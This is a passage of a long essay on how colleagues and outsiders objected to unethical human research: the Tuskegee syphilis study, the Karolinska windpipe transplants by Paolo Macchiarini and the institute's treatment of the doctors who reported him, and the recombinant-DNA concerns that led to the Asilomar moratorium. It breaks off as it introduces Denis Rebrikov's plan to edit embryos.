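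When the study began, doctors treated syphilis with a long and toxic course of arsenic and heavy metals. Even so, senior PHS physicians wrote in 1932 that adequate treatment practically guaranteed freedom from late damage, as Jay Katz points out in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*. Katz, a Yale bioethicist, sat on the federal panel that investigated the study after it was exposed. Penicillin later made treatment much easier. According to Reverby, research had shown by the mid-1940s that it cured early syphilis, and by the mid-1950s that it cured some latent cases, which have no symptoms.

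The PHS did not offer the men penicillin for their syphilis, but some got it anyway. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) notes that tables in the study's own publications list men who had received it. Reverby describes one man who was given the drug in hospital for pneumonia, and adds that none of this changes what the PHS intended. Katz found that the investigators had deliberately obstructed treatment for a number of the men.

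It is still unclear how many men died because of the study. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) gives the often-repeated figures of 28 men dead of syphilis, 100 with related complications, 40 wives infected and 19 children born with the disease. In 1969 a CDC official counted only seven deaths from syphilis, but he conceded that many of the autopsies were inaccurate. Reverby puts the number at 15 by that year, based on death certificates. Katz wrote that the lack of treatment had markedly reduced the life expectancy of at least forty men.

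### Thirteen papers and their readers

The National Library of Medicine's *Documents on the origin and development of the Tuskegee syphilis study*, a catalogue of the federal panel's working papers, lists 13 numbered articles from 1936 to 1971, the same number Reverby counts. Ten had "untreated syphilis in the male negro" in their titles, so a reader could learn the main facts from a table of contents. Ten of the 13 appeared in 1950 or later, when doctors already had penicillin.

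Most of the articles came out in journals of venereal disease and public health, whose readers knew better than almost anyone how to treat syphilis. In 1954 PHS researchers reported that syphilis with little or no treatment cut the life expectancy of people aged 25 to 50 by about 17%. They published this in both *Public Health Reports* and the Milbank Memorial Fund's journal. As far as Reverby could find, nobody at the fund's journal asked why the men were still untreated.

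Paul Cornely, the first Black president of the American Public Health Association, also taught the study at Howard University's medical school, and neither he nor his students objected. Cornely and the other outside readers were informed peers, with much firmer knowledge than most of He Jiankui's confidants had, because the Tuskegee researchers had published it.

### The objections, from 1955 to 1968

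The first known objection from outside the PHS came in 1955 from Count Gibson, an associate professor at the Medical College of Virginia. He heard a lecture by Sidney Olansky, a former colleague and one of the study's leading researchers. Gibson then read the papers published by that point and wrote to Olansky questioning the "ethics of the entire program", but the study continued.

Ten years later Irwin Schatz, a young cardiologist in Detroit, came across the twelfth paper while glancing through the *Archives of Internal Medicine* one evening, as he told Civil Beat (2013). On 11 June 1965 he wrote to its first author, Donald Rockwell, that the PHS and the doctors involved needed to "re-evaluate their moral judgments". Rockwell's co-author Anne Yobs, who worked at the CDC, handled the letter. In a memo to her superiors, quoted in an obituary of Schatz on Portside, she called it "the first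 letter of this type we have received" and said she did not plan to answer it. Schatz never got a reply. The Wall Street Journal found his letter in 1972 through a freedom of information request.

The PHS had received similar objections from two doctors at different institutions, but Yobs, who dealt with the second, may well have been unaware of Gibson's earlier complaint and believed no one had objected before.

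Peter Buxtun was harder to ignore, because he worked for the PHS and kept complaining. His job in San Francisco was to find people who might have syphilis and persuade them to be tested, so that doctors could treat them. The bioethicist Carl Elliott describes in *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, published in The American Scholar, how Buxtun overheard a co-worker talking about an Alabama man who had gone insane from the disease. PHS officials were upset because a doctor who had never heard of the study had given the man penicillin. Buxtun phoned the CDC and asked for everything it had on the study, and it sent him about ten reports.

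Buxtun went to the library to read about the Nuremberg trial of German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and he wrote a report comparing the study to their experiments. He recalls his boss asking him to forget the boss's name when the PHS came to fire Buxtun, because the boss had a family and wanted to keep his own job.

In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the PHS's venereal disease section, and asked whether anyone had told the men the nature of the study. Brown drafted a reply saying that the men were volunteers who could leave at any time, but apparently never sent it. Instead, he summoned Buxtun to a meeting in Atlanta in March 1967. By Buxtun's account, John Cutler, a senior PHS doctor deeply involved in the study, berated him and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun then read aloud a statement from one of Cutler's own reports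 that the men would never have agreed without the "suasion" of burial money.

Buxtun left the PHS in 1968 but wrote to Brown again that November, a few months after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. This time he warned that a study whose subjects were all Black men was "political dynamite". Bill Jenkins, a PHS epidemiologist and one of the first African Americans to work for the CDC, also tried to stop the study in the late 1960s and failed.

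Gibson, Schatz and Buxtun all wrote privately to people who were running the study or had written it up. A journal might have rejected a letter, but if one had printed Gibson's in 1955, Schatz would have had an ally and later readers would have had a reason to question the study.

### The 1969 review

Buxtun's complaints led to a review. On 6 February 1969 the CDC's director, David Sencer, held a three-hour meeting on whether to end the study. The CDC was therefore reviewing itself, as the Karolinska Institute in Sweden later did when it cleared a surgeon whom its own doctors had accused.

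Everyone at the meeting was a doctor or a statistician except Clyde Kiser, a sociologist from the Milbank Memorial Fund. None of them was Black or had training in medical ethics, according to the historian James Jones, whom Reverby quotes. Nobody mentioned the PHS's own guidelines on human experimentation, which the Surgeon General had issued in 1966.

Much of the discussion was about whether penicillin would now do the men more harm than good. When the drug kills syphilis bacteria, they release toxins that can endanger the patient, and many of the specialists worried about this reaction. Brown, who supplied the figure of seven deaths, spoke reassuringly about the men's health, and Kiser was surprised at how well they seemed to be doing. According to Kiser's notes, someone said that the state required informed consent but that the men were too poorly educated to have it explained to them.

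Kiser told Sencer that nobody would repeat such a study now because "the public conscience would not accept it". He still recommended that the fund keep paying for autopsies.

Gene Stollerman, who chaired the medicine department at the University of Tennessee Medical School, was the only person to object. Katz read a transcript in which one of the five members of the reviewing committee, evidently Stollerman, repeatedly said there was a moral obligation to treat the men. A PHS official's shorter account, that Stollerman thought the study was a "hot potato" and wondered whether the men could sue, makes him sound mainly worried about embarrassment. The other members, Katz wrote, seemed reassured by the idea that good relations with the local medical society would leave "no need to answer criticism".

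Sencer sent two advisers to Tuskegee to talk to the society, which by then was almost entirely Black. The record of what they told its members is missing. Sencer came to believe that local doctors supported the study and that the federal budget could not cover treatment or burials. He also could not see how the PHS would keep its promises to the families if the study ended. The PHS had introduced the burial money to get autopsies, and it was now also a reason to continue the study.

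Doubts persisted inside the CDC. In July 1970 Yobs, who had declined to answer Schatz five years earlier, recommended closing the study, citing changes in attitude and greater sensitivity to possible criticism. Two months later James Lucas, the assistant chief of the venereal disease division, wrote that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis". He also acknowledged that the data were suspect because so many of the men had received some treatment. But he recommended continuing to observe the 149 men who were still alive.

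### How the story reached the press

By the early 1970s Buxtun was at law school and telling friends, several of them journalists, about the study. One of them told him over pizza that reporters dealt with the news all day and wanted a break from it. About a month later, at a dinner party, he tried again with Edith Lederer, a junior reporter at the Associated Press in San Francisco. She asked whether he had documents, and he drove her to his apartment to see them.

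Lederer's bureau chief wanted someone more experienced to write the story. According to the AP journalist Allen Breed, Lederer gave the papers to the investigative reporter Jean Heller in Miami Beach, where Heller was covering the 1972 Democratic National Convention. Heller's article came out on 25 July and reached the front page of The New York Times. In the article, reprinted in TheGrio's *AP exposes the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2022), J.D. Millar, the CDC official then in charge of what remained of the study, told Heller that there had been "a definite serious moral problem" from the start and that there still was one.

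Buxtun had been complaining for almost six years when Heller published. The government announced an investigating panel on 24 August, and the study ended nearly four months after the article, according to Associated Press' *50th anniversary* (2022). Senate hearings and a lawsuit followed, and in 1975 the government settled, paying $37,500 to each survivor who had had syphilis and smaller sums to the other men and to families.

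Doctors could already have read the central facts in the journals, and CDC officials had heard the ethical objection several times. Heller's article brought both to people who had no stake in the study and could hold the government accountable for it.

### Why so few readers objected

Racism is an important part of the explanation. The researchers assumed that poor Black men in rural Alabama would never seek treatment, which Katz calls completely unwarranted. Anyone who shared that assumption could think the PHS was only watching what would have happened anyway. In 1936, a senior investigator called this an "unusual opportunity".

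But Cornely was Black, and so were the staff of the Tuskegee Institute, the college whose hospital helped with the study. The Milbank Memorial Fund sent its cheques to the institute, and Reverby suggests that the institute's role may have eased any concerns the fund had about racism. Class may also have mattered, since a medical professor of any race lived very differently from a sharecropper and was unlikely to know any of the men.

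Doctors also had reasons to trust the PHS, or at least to avoid antagonising it. It was the national authority on syphilis, and several Surgeons General served on the Milbank Memorial Fund's boards. One of them, Leroy Burney, had worked on the study as a young officer and was running the fund when the story broke. A colleague who later nominated Schatz for an award wrote that criticising such prominent people could have harmed his career. Elliott points out that Buxtun faced less of this pressure because he was not a doctor, did not plan a career in public health and had bosses who were not involved in the study.

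The form of the papers made the work look normal. Martha Solomon, a communications scholar who analysed them, argued that the conventions of scientific writing helped to obscure the moral issues. The later papers called the men "volunteers". By 1964 the series had been running for 28 years and had reached its twelfth instalment, so a reader could naturally assume that an editor or an earlier reader would have spoken up if something were badly wrong. This resembles the bystander effect, except that the bystanders were spread over decades and most never met.

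Pluralistic ignorance fits less well, because it requires people to be privately worried. Cornely later said that he had thought of himself as an activist, "yet here right under my nose something is happening and I'm blind". George Silver, a public health physician who spoke out about unequal medical care, sat on the Milbank Memorial Fund's technical board. In January 1969 the fund sent him a list of new grants that included $700 to continue the "Study of Untreated Syphilis". He apparently saw no problem with it, though twenty years later he criticised a journal article for leaving the study out of its history of the field.

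Cornely and Silver needed someone to point out that the men had a treatable disease and had not agreed to go without treatment. Schatz had done that in a letter, but only a few people at the CDC saw it. Hearing that their colleagues were secretly worried would not have helped Cornely and Silver, because they were not worried themselves.

### Did the study meet the standards of its time?

Some of the people involved defended the study by saying standards were different then. Robert Ebert, a former dean of Harvard Medical School who had also led the Milbank Memorial Fund, told its board in 1992 that the study had taken place before informed consent and belonged in "the context of the time". Cutler went further, saying in documentaries from the early 1990s that people had "grossly misunderstood" the work and comparing the men to soldiers sent to war in the national interest.

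Ebert had a point about what doctors did. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 abusive studies that had appeared in medical journals with little apparent protest. Four months later the fund's technical board discussed research ethics, and nobody brought up Tuskegee. Doctors had also disagreed about how dangerous the older drugs were and how much penicillin could help men infected for decades.

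The written standards were much stricter. Katz quotes the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote in 1865 that doctors must never perform an experiment that might harm the subject, however useful to science. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trial of the German doctors, makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Representatives of the American Medical Association testified at that trial, and Katz thinks their evidence clearly implied that research like the Tuskegee study would be intolerable in any civilised country. But Elliott writes that Americans thought only Nazis needed such formal oversight. The 1966 guidelines were the PHS's own, yet it did not review the study under them. Katz considers the medical disputes beside the point, because the researchers never told the men that treatment existed or let them choose whether to have it.

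The defence is therefore more plausible for someone who read the first paper in 1936 than for someone who read the twelfth in 1964. By then there was a cure and a published code, and Schatz needed only the article to see that the study was wrong. The PHS was also paying Buxtun to find people with syphilis in San Francisco so that doctors could cure them. When Buxtun challenged the study, Cutler told him that the men were volunteers, and Brown had written the same in the reply he apparently never sent. They would hardly have chosen that answer if they had thought consent was unnecessary.

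## The Karolinska windpipe transplants and the doctors who reported them

Gibson and Schatz knew about the Tuskegee study only from a lecture and published papers. The four doctors who reported the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini worked at his hospital in Stockholm. They had cared for one of his patients and could check his papers against the medical records. They complained through the official channel, and an outside expert largely agreed with them. Their university cleared Macchiarini anyway, and later found one of the four guilty of misconduct.

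The university was the Karolinska Institute, whose professors choose the winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine. It works closely with the Karolinska University Hospital, which is a separate organisation. Macchiarini worked part-time at each.

### A windpipe seeded with the patient's own cells

Surgeons have long looked for a way to replace the windpipe when a tumour or an injury has destroyed too much of it. In Barcelona in 2008, Macchiarini took a windpipe from a dead donor, stripped it down to the cartilage and seeded it with cells from the patient's bone marrow. In theory, according to The New York Review of Books, these cells would turn into windpipe cells, and the graft would then work normally without drugs to prevent rejection.

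Pierre Delaere, a Belgian surgeon, objected in *The Lancet* a few months after Macchiarini's team reported the Barcelona operation there. According to *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter*, Delaere pointed out that nobody had ever seen so much tissue regrow without a blood supply. He thought that building a working windpipe this way was impossible with the knowledge of the time. *The Lancet* retracted the Barcelona report and a five-year follow-up in 2023. Sweden's national misconduct board had already found that the claim of an immediately functional airway was false, according to *Retraction* (2024), a notice withdrawing a related article.

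In 2011 Macchiarini began using a plastic tube in place of the donor windpipe. He again seeded it with bone marrow cells, and he gave growth-stimulating drugs to at least the first two patients. Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), which summarises the physician Kjell Asplund's inquiry into the hospital, reports that earlier animal experiments had produced mixed results. Macchiarini's team had transplanted windpipes between pigs with some success, and other researchers had grown a lining on a different synthetic material. But nobody had tested the combination in a whole animal before he used it in patients.

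Oscar Simonson, a junior doctor and doctoral student, put synthetic windpipes into rats in late 2012 and early 2013, after all three Stockholm patients had received theirs. The doctors who reported Macchiarini wrote in Sjukhusläkaren, a Swedish magazine for hospital doctors, that the rats developed chronic inflammation and infection and that their windpipes eventually became blocked.

### What happened to the patients

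Andemariam Beyene, a 36-year-old Eritrean doctoral student living in Iceland, had been treated for a rare cancer of the windpipe, and his doctors suspected it had returned. Macchiarini gave him a plastic windpipe on 9 June 2011. Beyene went home after a month and finished his doctorate, but he suffered repeated infections and developed a fistula (an abnormal opening) between his airway and oesophagus. He died in January 2014. The autopsy showed that the graft had come loose.

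It also found no cancer. The outside expert, Gerdin, suspected in his report, *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014* (2015), that the cancer might not have returned. A scan had looked suspicious, but biopsies before and during the operation showed no tumour, and nobody seems to have examined the tissue that Macchiarini removed.

The next patient was a 30-year-old American with windpipe cancer. He had his operation in November 2011 and died the following March. No one appears to have performed an autopsy, so it is unclear whether the graft or the cancer killed him.

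The last patient was a 22-year-old Turkish woman whose windpipe other surgeons had damaged during an operation for excessive hand sweating. Macchiarini gave her a synthetic windpipe in August 2012, and another in July 2013 when the first began to collapse. Her kidneys failed, she lost her oesophagus, and she spent more than three years in intensive care. She died in an American hospital in March 2017.

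The hospital defended the operations as attempts to save lives when other treatments had run out. Asplund's inquiry found that none of the three patients had faced an immediate threat to life, but judged that cancer would probably have killed the two men eventually and that infections seriously endangered the woman.

Macchiarini also operated in other countries. According to BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini*, seven of the nine people worldwide who had received synthetic windpipes had died by 2016. The Turkish woman, one of the two survivors, has since died, bringing the total to at least eight. *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* gives a total of about twenty patients, which appears to include those who received donor windpipes.

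### Who could see the danger

The institute had warnings before it hired Macchiarini. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016) reports the results of an inquiry commissioned by the institute's board. In 2010 the institute learned that Macchiarini had been blocked from a professorship in Italy, that there were doubts about his research and that his CV contained falsehoods. Nobody gave these details to the recruitment committee. The vice-chancellor, who runs the institute, had started the recruitment and took an active part in it, and the head of the department thought the decision had already been made.

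The hospital asked for references only late in the hiring process. Macchiarini's former colleagues in Italy, Germany and Spain questioned how he chose patients for surgery, but the hospital hired him under some pressure from the institute.

Specialists from several fields met before the operations on Beyene and the American and supported going ahead. Asplund's inquiry found that they had not discussed the scientific basis or the likely risks. Nobody held such a meeting for the Turkish woman, and the team did not properly consider how Beyene was doing before it operated on her.

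By late 2013 the hospital's managers had decided, based on what they had seen, to stop the transplants and end Macchiarini's employment there. The institute still renewed his professorship, using in the proposal a description of his work that it had asked him to write. His department also approved outside work in the Russian city of Krasnodar, where he planned to operate on more patients, whom the hospital's decision did not protect.

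Macchiarini's co-authors could also have asked questions. The 2011 *Lancet* paper on Beyene had 28 authors, who all declared that they had had access to the data and accepted responsibility for its validity. Many were laboratory scientists who probably never saw him after the operation. But any of them could have asked the doctors in Iceland how he was, and two of those doctors were co-authors. Murray and Wilmshurst (2026), in *UCL’s Research Misconduct Network*, similarly argue that colleagues in London should have questioned such implausible claims before operating on patients.

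### Checking the papers against the records

In 2013 Thomas Fux, who was looking after the Turkish woman, asked Simonson and the surgeons Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Matthias Corbascio to help him save her. While trying to work out why she was so ill, they discovered that Macchiarini's papers described failed operations as successes. *The Applicants’ Observations on the Facts* (2024), a court filing by Centrum för rättvisa, the law firm representing several of the doctors, gives their account of what followed.

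Grinnemo co-authored the paper on Beyene. He had stitched Beyene up after the transplant and later wrote a description of Beyene's condition a month after surgery. Beyene moved to another hospital soon after the operation, so Grinnemo had little chance to follow his recovery.

On 21 February 2014 Grinnemo, Corbascio and Simonson told managers at the institute and the hospital what they had found. The doctors say in Sjukhusläkaren that Grinnemo personally gave the details to Anders Hamsten, vice-chancellor since 2013. They say Hamsten replied that Macchiarini could continue to operate outside Sweden.

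In June, the three filed a formal complaint about a paper on artificial oesophagi in rats. Simonson had taken the scan that was supposed to show a smooth, open oesophagus, and he had removed his name from the paper because he disagreed with that interpretation. Gerdin had a radiologist examine the original images, and the apparent wall of the oesophagus turned out to be the tube through which Simonson had injected dye.

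In August the three, now joined by Fux, submitted a second complaint, covering six more papers, and they added to it in September. They had compared the patients' records with the published claims. The table lists some of the discrepancies that Gerdin confirmed.

| Paper | Published claim | What Gerdin found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Lancet*, 2011 | Five months after surgery, Beyene had no symptoms and an almost normal airway | No record of an examination at five months; he was back in hospital, ill and 7 kg lighter, three days before the paper appeared online |
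| *The Lancet*, 2012 | After eight months, a healthy lining covered the graft | Records of a fistula and a stent; Macchiarini cited an examination that took place after he had returned the proofs |
| *Biomaterials*, 2013 | After five months, the Turkish woman's graft was open and free of inflammation | Infection, a fistula and a stent |
| *Biomaterials*, 2014 | Beyene had a chronic fistula that needed treatment | He had died more than a month before the journal accepted the paper |

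The 2011 paper also stated that a local ethics committee had approved the transplant, but the regional review board had no application for the project.

The complaint contained at least one mistake. The doctors said that Beyene's consent form was dated 17 days after his operation. Gerdin found that the hospital had scanned the form before the operation, so the date must have been wrong. The form covered only the surgery, so Beyene had still not consented to take part in a study. The mistake shows why an investigator has to check even a careful report, and why they should not dismiss the rest of it because of one error.

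### Threats and a police report

The doctors say that the institute's managers called them to repeated meetings, warned them that they could "get in trouble" and accused them of stealing data. In November 2014 someone leaked their report to The New York Times, which published the main allegations. Hamsten then said he would ask for an external inquiry.

Elliott's *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini* describes what happened to the doctors next. According to Simonson, they were told they had violated patient privacy and would be fired immediately. They were not fired, but in December the institute told them to expect a formal warning, the last step before dismissal. It also reported them to the police, who questioned Corbascio in a windowless room, an experience he recalled as "pretty scary."

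The doctors could not have shown that the papers were false without using patients' records. Patient privacy is a serious duty, and an employer may reasonably ask whether staff have respected it. But the institute called the police while it was still deciding whether the doctors' complaint was justified, and anyone else thinking of coming forward would have seen how it treated them. An independent recipient with a legal right to see the records could have taken over the evidence and spared the doctors much of this risk.

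### How the vice-chancellor cleared Macchiarini

The institute gave the doctors' complaints to Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala University. He asked to read the digital records of all three patients with hospital staff present, but was refused and had to rely on paper copies. In May 2015 he concluded that all seven papers involved misconduct and that Macchiarini bore the main responsibility.

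Macchiarini denied misconduct. He said that his clinical colleagues had not told him about some complications, that he had no access to the hospital's records and that he was absent for most clinical decisions about Beyene. But in the 2011 paper he had described himself as responsible for Beyene's care before and after the operation. Not knowing would also have been a weak defence, because the Swedish definition of misconduct that Gerdin used covers negligence as well as deceit.

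On 28 August 2015 Hamsten cleared Macchiarini of misconduct but decided that the research fell short of the institute's standards. *The Macchiarini case*, Karolinska Institutet's own timeline, explains that Hamsten relied on new information in the responses from Macchiarini and the co-authors. Hamsten did not ask Gerdin about this information. Gerdin later reviewed it on his own initiative and told Hamsten that his conclusion had not changed.

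Heckscher and colleagues called the decision poorly justified. They also found that the institute had never referred any of the six misconduct cases against Macchiarini to the national ethics board, although the rules directed it to.

Hamsten had a stake in the answer. He had taken part in extending Macchiarini's contract after the hospital stopped the transplants, and had made clear that he wanted Macchiarini to have a permanent professorship. The institute had also cited the operations as research successes. A finding of misconduct would have meant that Hamsten had been wrong to support Macchiarini despite several warnings. He may still have sincerely found the new material convincing, but because he had not let the expert respond to it, outsiders had little reason to trust his judgement.

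Organisations with less at stake acted sooner. Sweden's medicines regulator reported the hospital to the police in April 2015, and the health inspectorate did so in June. That month the Swedish Research Council, a public funder, stopped paying Macchiarini's grant. All three had seen enough to intervene while the institute was still defending Macchiarini. They had different questions to answer, however, so their actions do not prove that Hamsten was biased.

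Delaere complained to the institute in June 2014, and its ethics committee replied that his objections concerned scientific theory and that he had not substantiated the charge of misconduct. The institute cleared Macchiarini of that complaint in April 2015. Delaere could argue that the method was impossible, but he did not have the records that showed what had happened to the patients. The four doctors had those records, but they had no more success than he did.

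### The documentary and the trials

In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast *The Experiments*, a three-part documentary that showed how patients had suffered and died. On 4 February the institute's board ordered the Heckscher inquiry but said it still had confidence in Hamsten. He resigned nine days later, and the dean of research resigned soon after. The institute reopened the misconduct cases in February and dismissed Macchiarini in March. After the inquiries reported in the autumn, the government sacked the entire board, according to The BMJ.

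The institute had received the doctors' analysis more than a year earlier. The documentary showed the patients to the public, and the institute's leaders could no longer handle the matter only through their own procedure.

The criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors closed their investigation in 2017, reopened it the next year and charged Macchiarini with aggravated assault in 2020. In 2022 a district court convicted him of causing bodily harm to one patient and gave him a suspended sentence. On 21 June 2023 an appeal court convicted him of aggravated assault against all three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal that October. By April 2024 the Swedish authorities had approved his request to serve the sentence in Spain, but Spain had not yet agreed.

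Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026) reports that the publisher Elsevier had still not begun examining two of Macchiarini's papers more than a year after critics asked it to retract them.

### When the reporters are also authors

On 25 June 2018 the institute found seven researchers, including Macchiarini and Grinnemo, responsible for misconduct in the six papers from the doctors' second complaint. It found Simonson and Corbascio "blameworthy", a lesser finding. Fux was not an author of any of the papers. *Grinnemo and Others v. Sweden* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) notes that Swedish law did not allow an appeal against the institute's decision.

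There is a good case for holding Grinnemo partly responsible. He had signed the *Lancet* declaration, and the description of Beyene's recovery was based partly on his text. Gerdin, who upheld the main complaints, thought Grinnemo should have known of some defects in that paper, and that Grinnemo, Simonson and Corbascio should have known of some in the 2013 paper. They reported the first paper 34 months after it was submitted and the second after 18 months. If reporting cancelled all responsibility, an author could sign anything and escape blame by coming forward when exposure seemed likely. The ruling also came from a new vice-chancellor, Ole Petter Ottersen, after a national expert group had examined the papers.

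The doctors reply that they had minor roles and that Macchiarini misled them. In Centrum för rättvisa's *The Applicants’ Reply to the Government’s Observations on the Admissibility and Merits* (2024), their lawyers call the ruling retaliation by an institute that was "prosecutor and judge in its own case". The change of vice-chancellor makes deliberate revenge less likely, but the institute was still judging people who had embarrassed it.

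The doctors described severe consequences in their court filing. Grinnemo won no research grant of his own for about four years, until 2022, and Uppsala University delayed his promotion. Simonson lost his chance at grants reserved for junior researchers. Corbascio gave up his research career and moved to Denmark to work as a clinician. Katarina Le Blanc, a co-author who had reported a different dangerous study at the institute, was also found responsible for misconduct. Two cancer charities barred her from applying for grants for several years, and her research group broke up.

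Much of this damage came from funders and journals that acted on the institute's ruling. *The Lancet* published a notice that named Grinnemo and Le Blanc alongside Macchiarini. The notice said the judgement rested on intent to deceive or on negligence, but not which applied to whom.

A co-author who discovers a fraud today could conclude from this that it is safer to stay silent. Some of the authors who said nothing were blamed too, but only because the four doctors had exposed the problems in the papers. Without such a report, there is a fair chance that nobody will ever look. People who took part in the work often have the best evidence, and an institution that punishes those who come forward as it punishes everyone else involved will hear from fewer of them.

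The institute can hold such people responsible and still give them credit for reporting. It had already recognised mitigating circumstances for two junior authors when it ruled on the rat paper in 2016. It could treat an early, voluntary report as a mitigating circumstance too, and say so in its decision so that funders and journals would know who had exposed the errors. People who report before anyone else is investigating should get the most credit, since they have the most to lose and can prevent the most harm.

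Grinnemo, Simonson, Corbascio and Le Blanc challenged the ruling in the Swedish courts. An administrative court held that the ruling did not determine their civil rights, so the ban on appeals could stand, and the higher courts declined to hear the case. They then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which put questions to the Swedish government in 2023. There was no sign of a judgment by late 2026. Sweden has meanwhile created a national board to judge research misconduct, and the government proposed letting researchers appeal the board's decisions in court. In 2023 the board, rather than the institute, found misconduct in two more of Macchiarini's papers.

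## Experiments that colleagues questioned in time

The Karolinska doctors found the evidence against Macchiarini after all three Stockholm patients had received plastic windpipes. Colleagues sometimes object earlier, while an experiment is still a plan, as they did in 1971 over a tumour virus, in 2019 over a Russian proposal to edit human embryos, and in 2024 over bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

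### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. One piece came from SV40, a monkey virus that can make hamster cells grow uncontrollably. Berg wanted to know whether the virus could carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and whether the genes would work there.

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory, had a related project. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she intended to copy SV40 genes by putting them into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In June she took a course on animal cells and viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught it, led a discussion about safety, and Mertz described her plan to the class.

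Pollack was alarmed. In *Bridging evolutionary barriers, Robert Pollack*, an interview for the teaching website DNAi, he recalls asking her whether the altered bacterium might settle in someone's gut and cause colon tumours. He then phoned Berg and raised the same concern.

In DNAi's *Reaction to outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg says his first reaction was that "this was absurd". Millions of children had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine, and nobody had linked it to any tumours. Berg suggested using DNA that could not leave the bacterial cell. Pollack replied that bacteria in the gut might still pass it to other organisms. Berg thought this highly unlikely, but he kept talking to Pollack and consulted other colleagues, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. He eventually decided he could not say with complete confidence that the risk was zero.

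That winter Berg suspended the work, and early in 1972 he assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to copy SV40 in *E. coli*. He later suspected that he would have carried on despite Pollack's objection if David Jackson, who had built the first recombinant molecule, had not been leaving for a job in Michigan.

Sources differ on what Berg gave up. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had never planned to put the recombinant DNA into bacteria. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes such a plan, which Berg dropped after a few months. Berg may have been thinking of his own experiment in mammalian cells, while the bacterial one was mainly Mertz's.

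Mertz had already told Berg that she would not go ahead. She had not seriously considered the risk before Pollack raised it, and she was uneasy about helping to develop genetic engineering at all. In June 1972 she used a much easier method to make molecules that could in theory multiply inside *E. coli*. When someone at a conference that August asked whether she had tested this, she said she had destroyed the molecules in a steam steriliser because of the possible hazard.

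Berg had also presented his work to a summer school in Erice, Sicily, a few weeks after Pollack's call. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* he recalls about eighty people drinking beer and arguing about genetic engineering until midnight. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said nothing all evening, even when Berg asked for his opinion. Cobb thinks Crick was preoccupied with a new theory and had come to distrust his own judgement on social questions. Crick later told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, but he never said so in public. Berg had plenty of other critics by then, so Crick's silence did little damage.

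### From one laboratory to a moratorium

Pollack's call stopped work in only one laboratory. In January 1973 Berg brought virologists and safety specialists together at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. He told them that not even trying to define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale was more worried that precautions would hold back cancer research. He said that even if five or ten people died, this might be a small loss compared with the number of people the research would save.

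In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA and made them multiply in *E. coli*. Their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Some scientists there were worried, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

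By then other scientists were asking for the bacterial DNA needed for such work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. He had kept his promise to Pollack, but it applied only to him.

On 26 July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply by itself, as Mertz had planned to do. The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Cohen and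 Boyer, whose method had made the question urgent, signed the letter too. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976.

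In early 1977 UCSF researchers competing to copy the rat insulin gene broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread.

Pollack deserves only part of the credit for the moratorium, because the scientists who heard Boyer raised the alarm independently. But Pollack had made Berg take the problem seriously two years earlier, so when the Academy needed someone to lead its committee, it could choose a prominent scientist who had already postponed his own experiment.

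### Denis Rebrikov's announcement

In June 2019, about seven months after the world learned of He Jiankui's gene-edited twins, the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he also wanted to transfer edited embryos, possibly before the end of the year. He ran a gene-editing laboratory at a large state fertility clinic. Like He Jiankui, he planned to disable the CCR5 gene, but he wanted to work with women whose HIV responded poorly to drugs and who might therefore infect a child during pregnancy.

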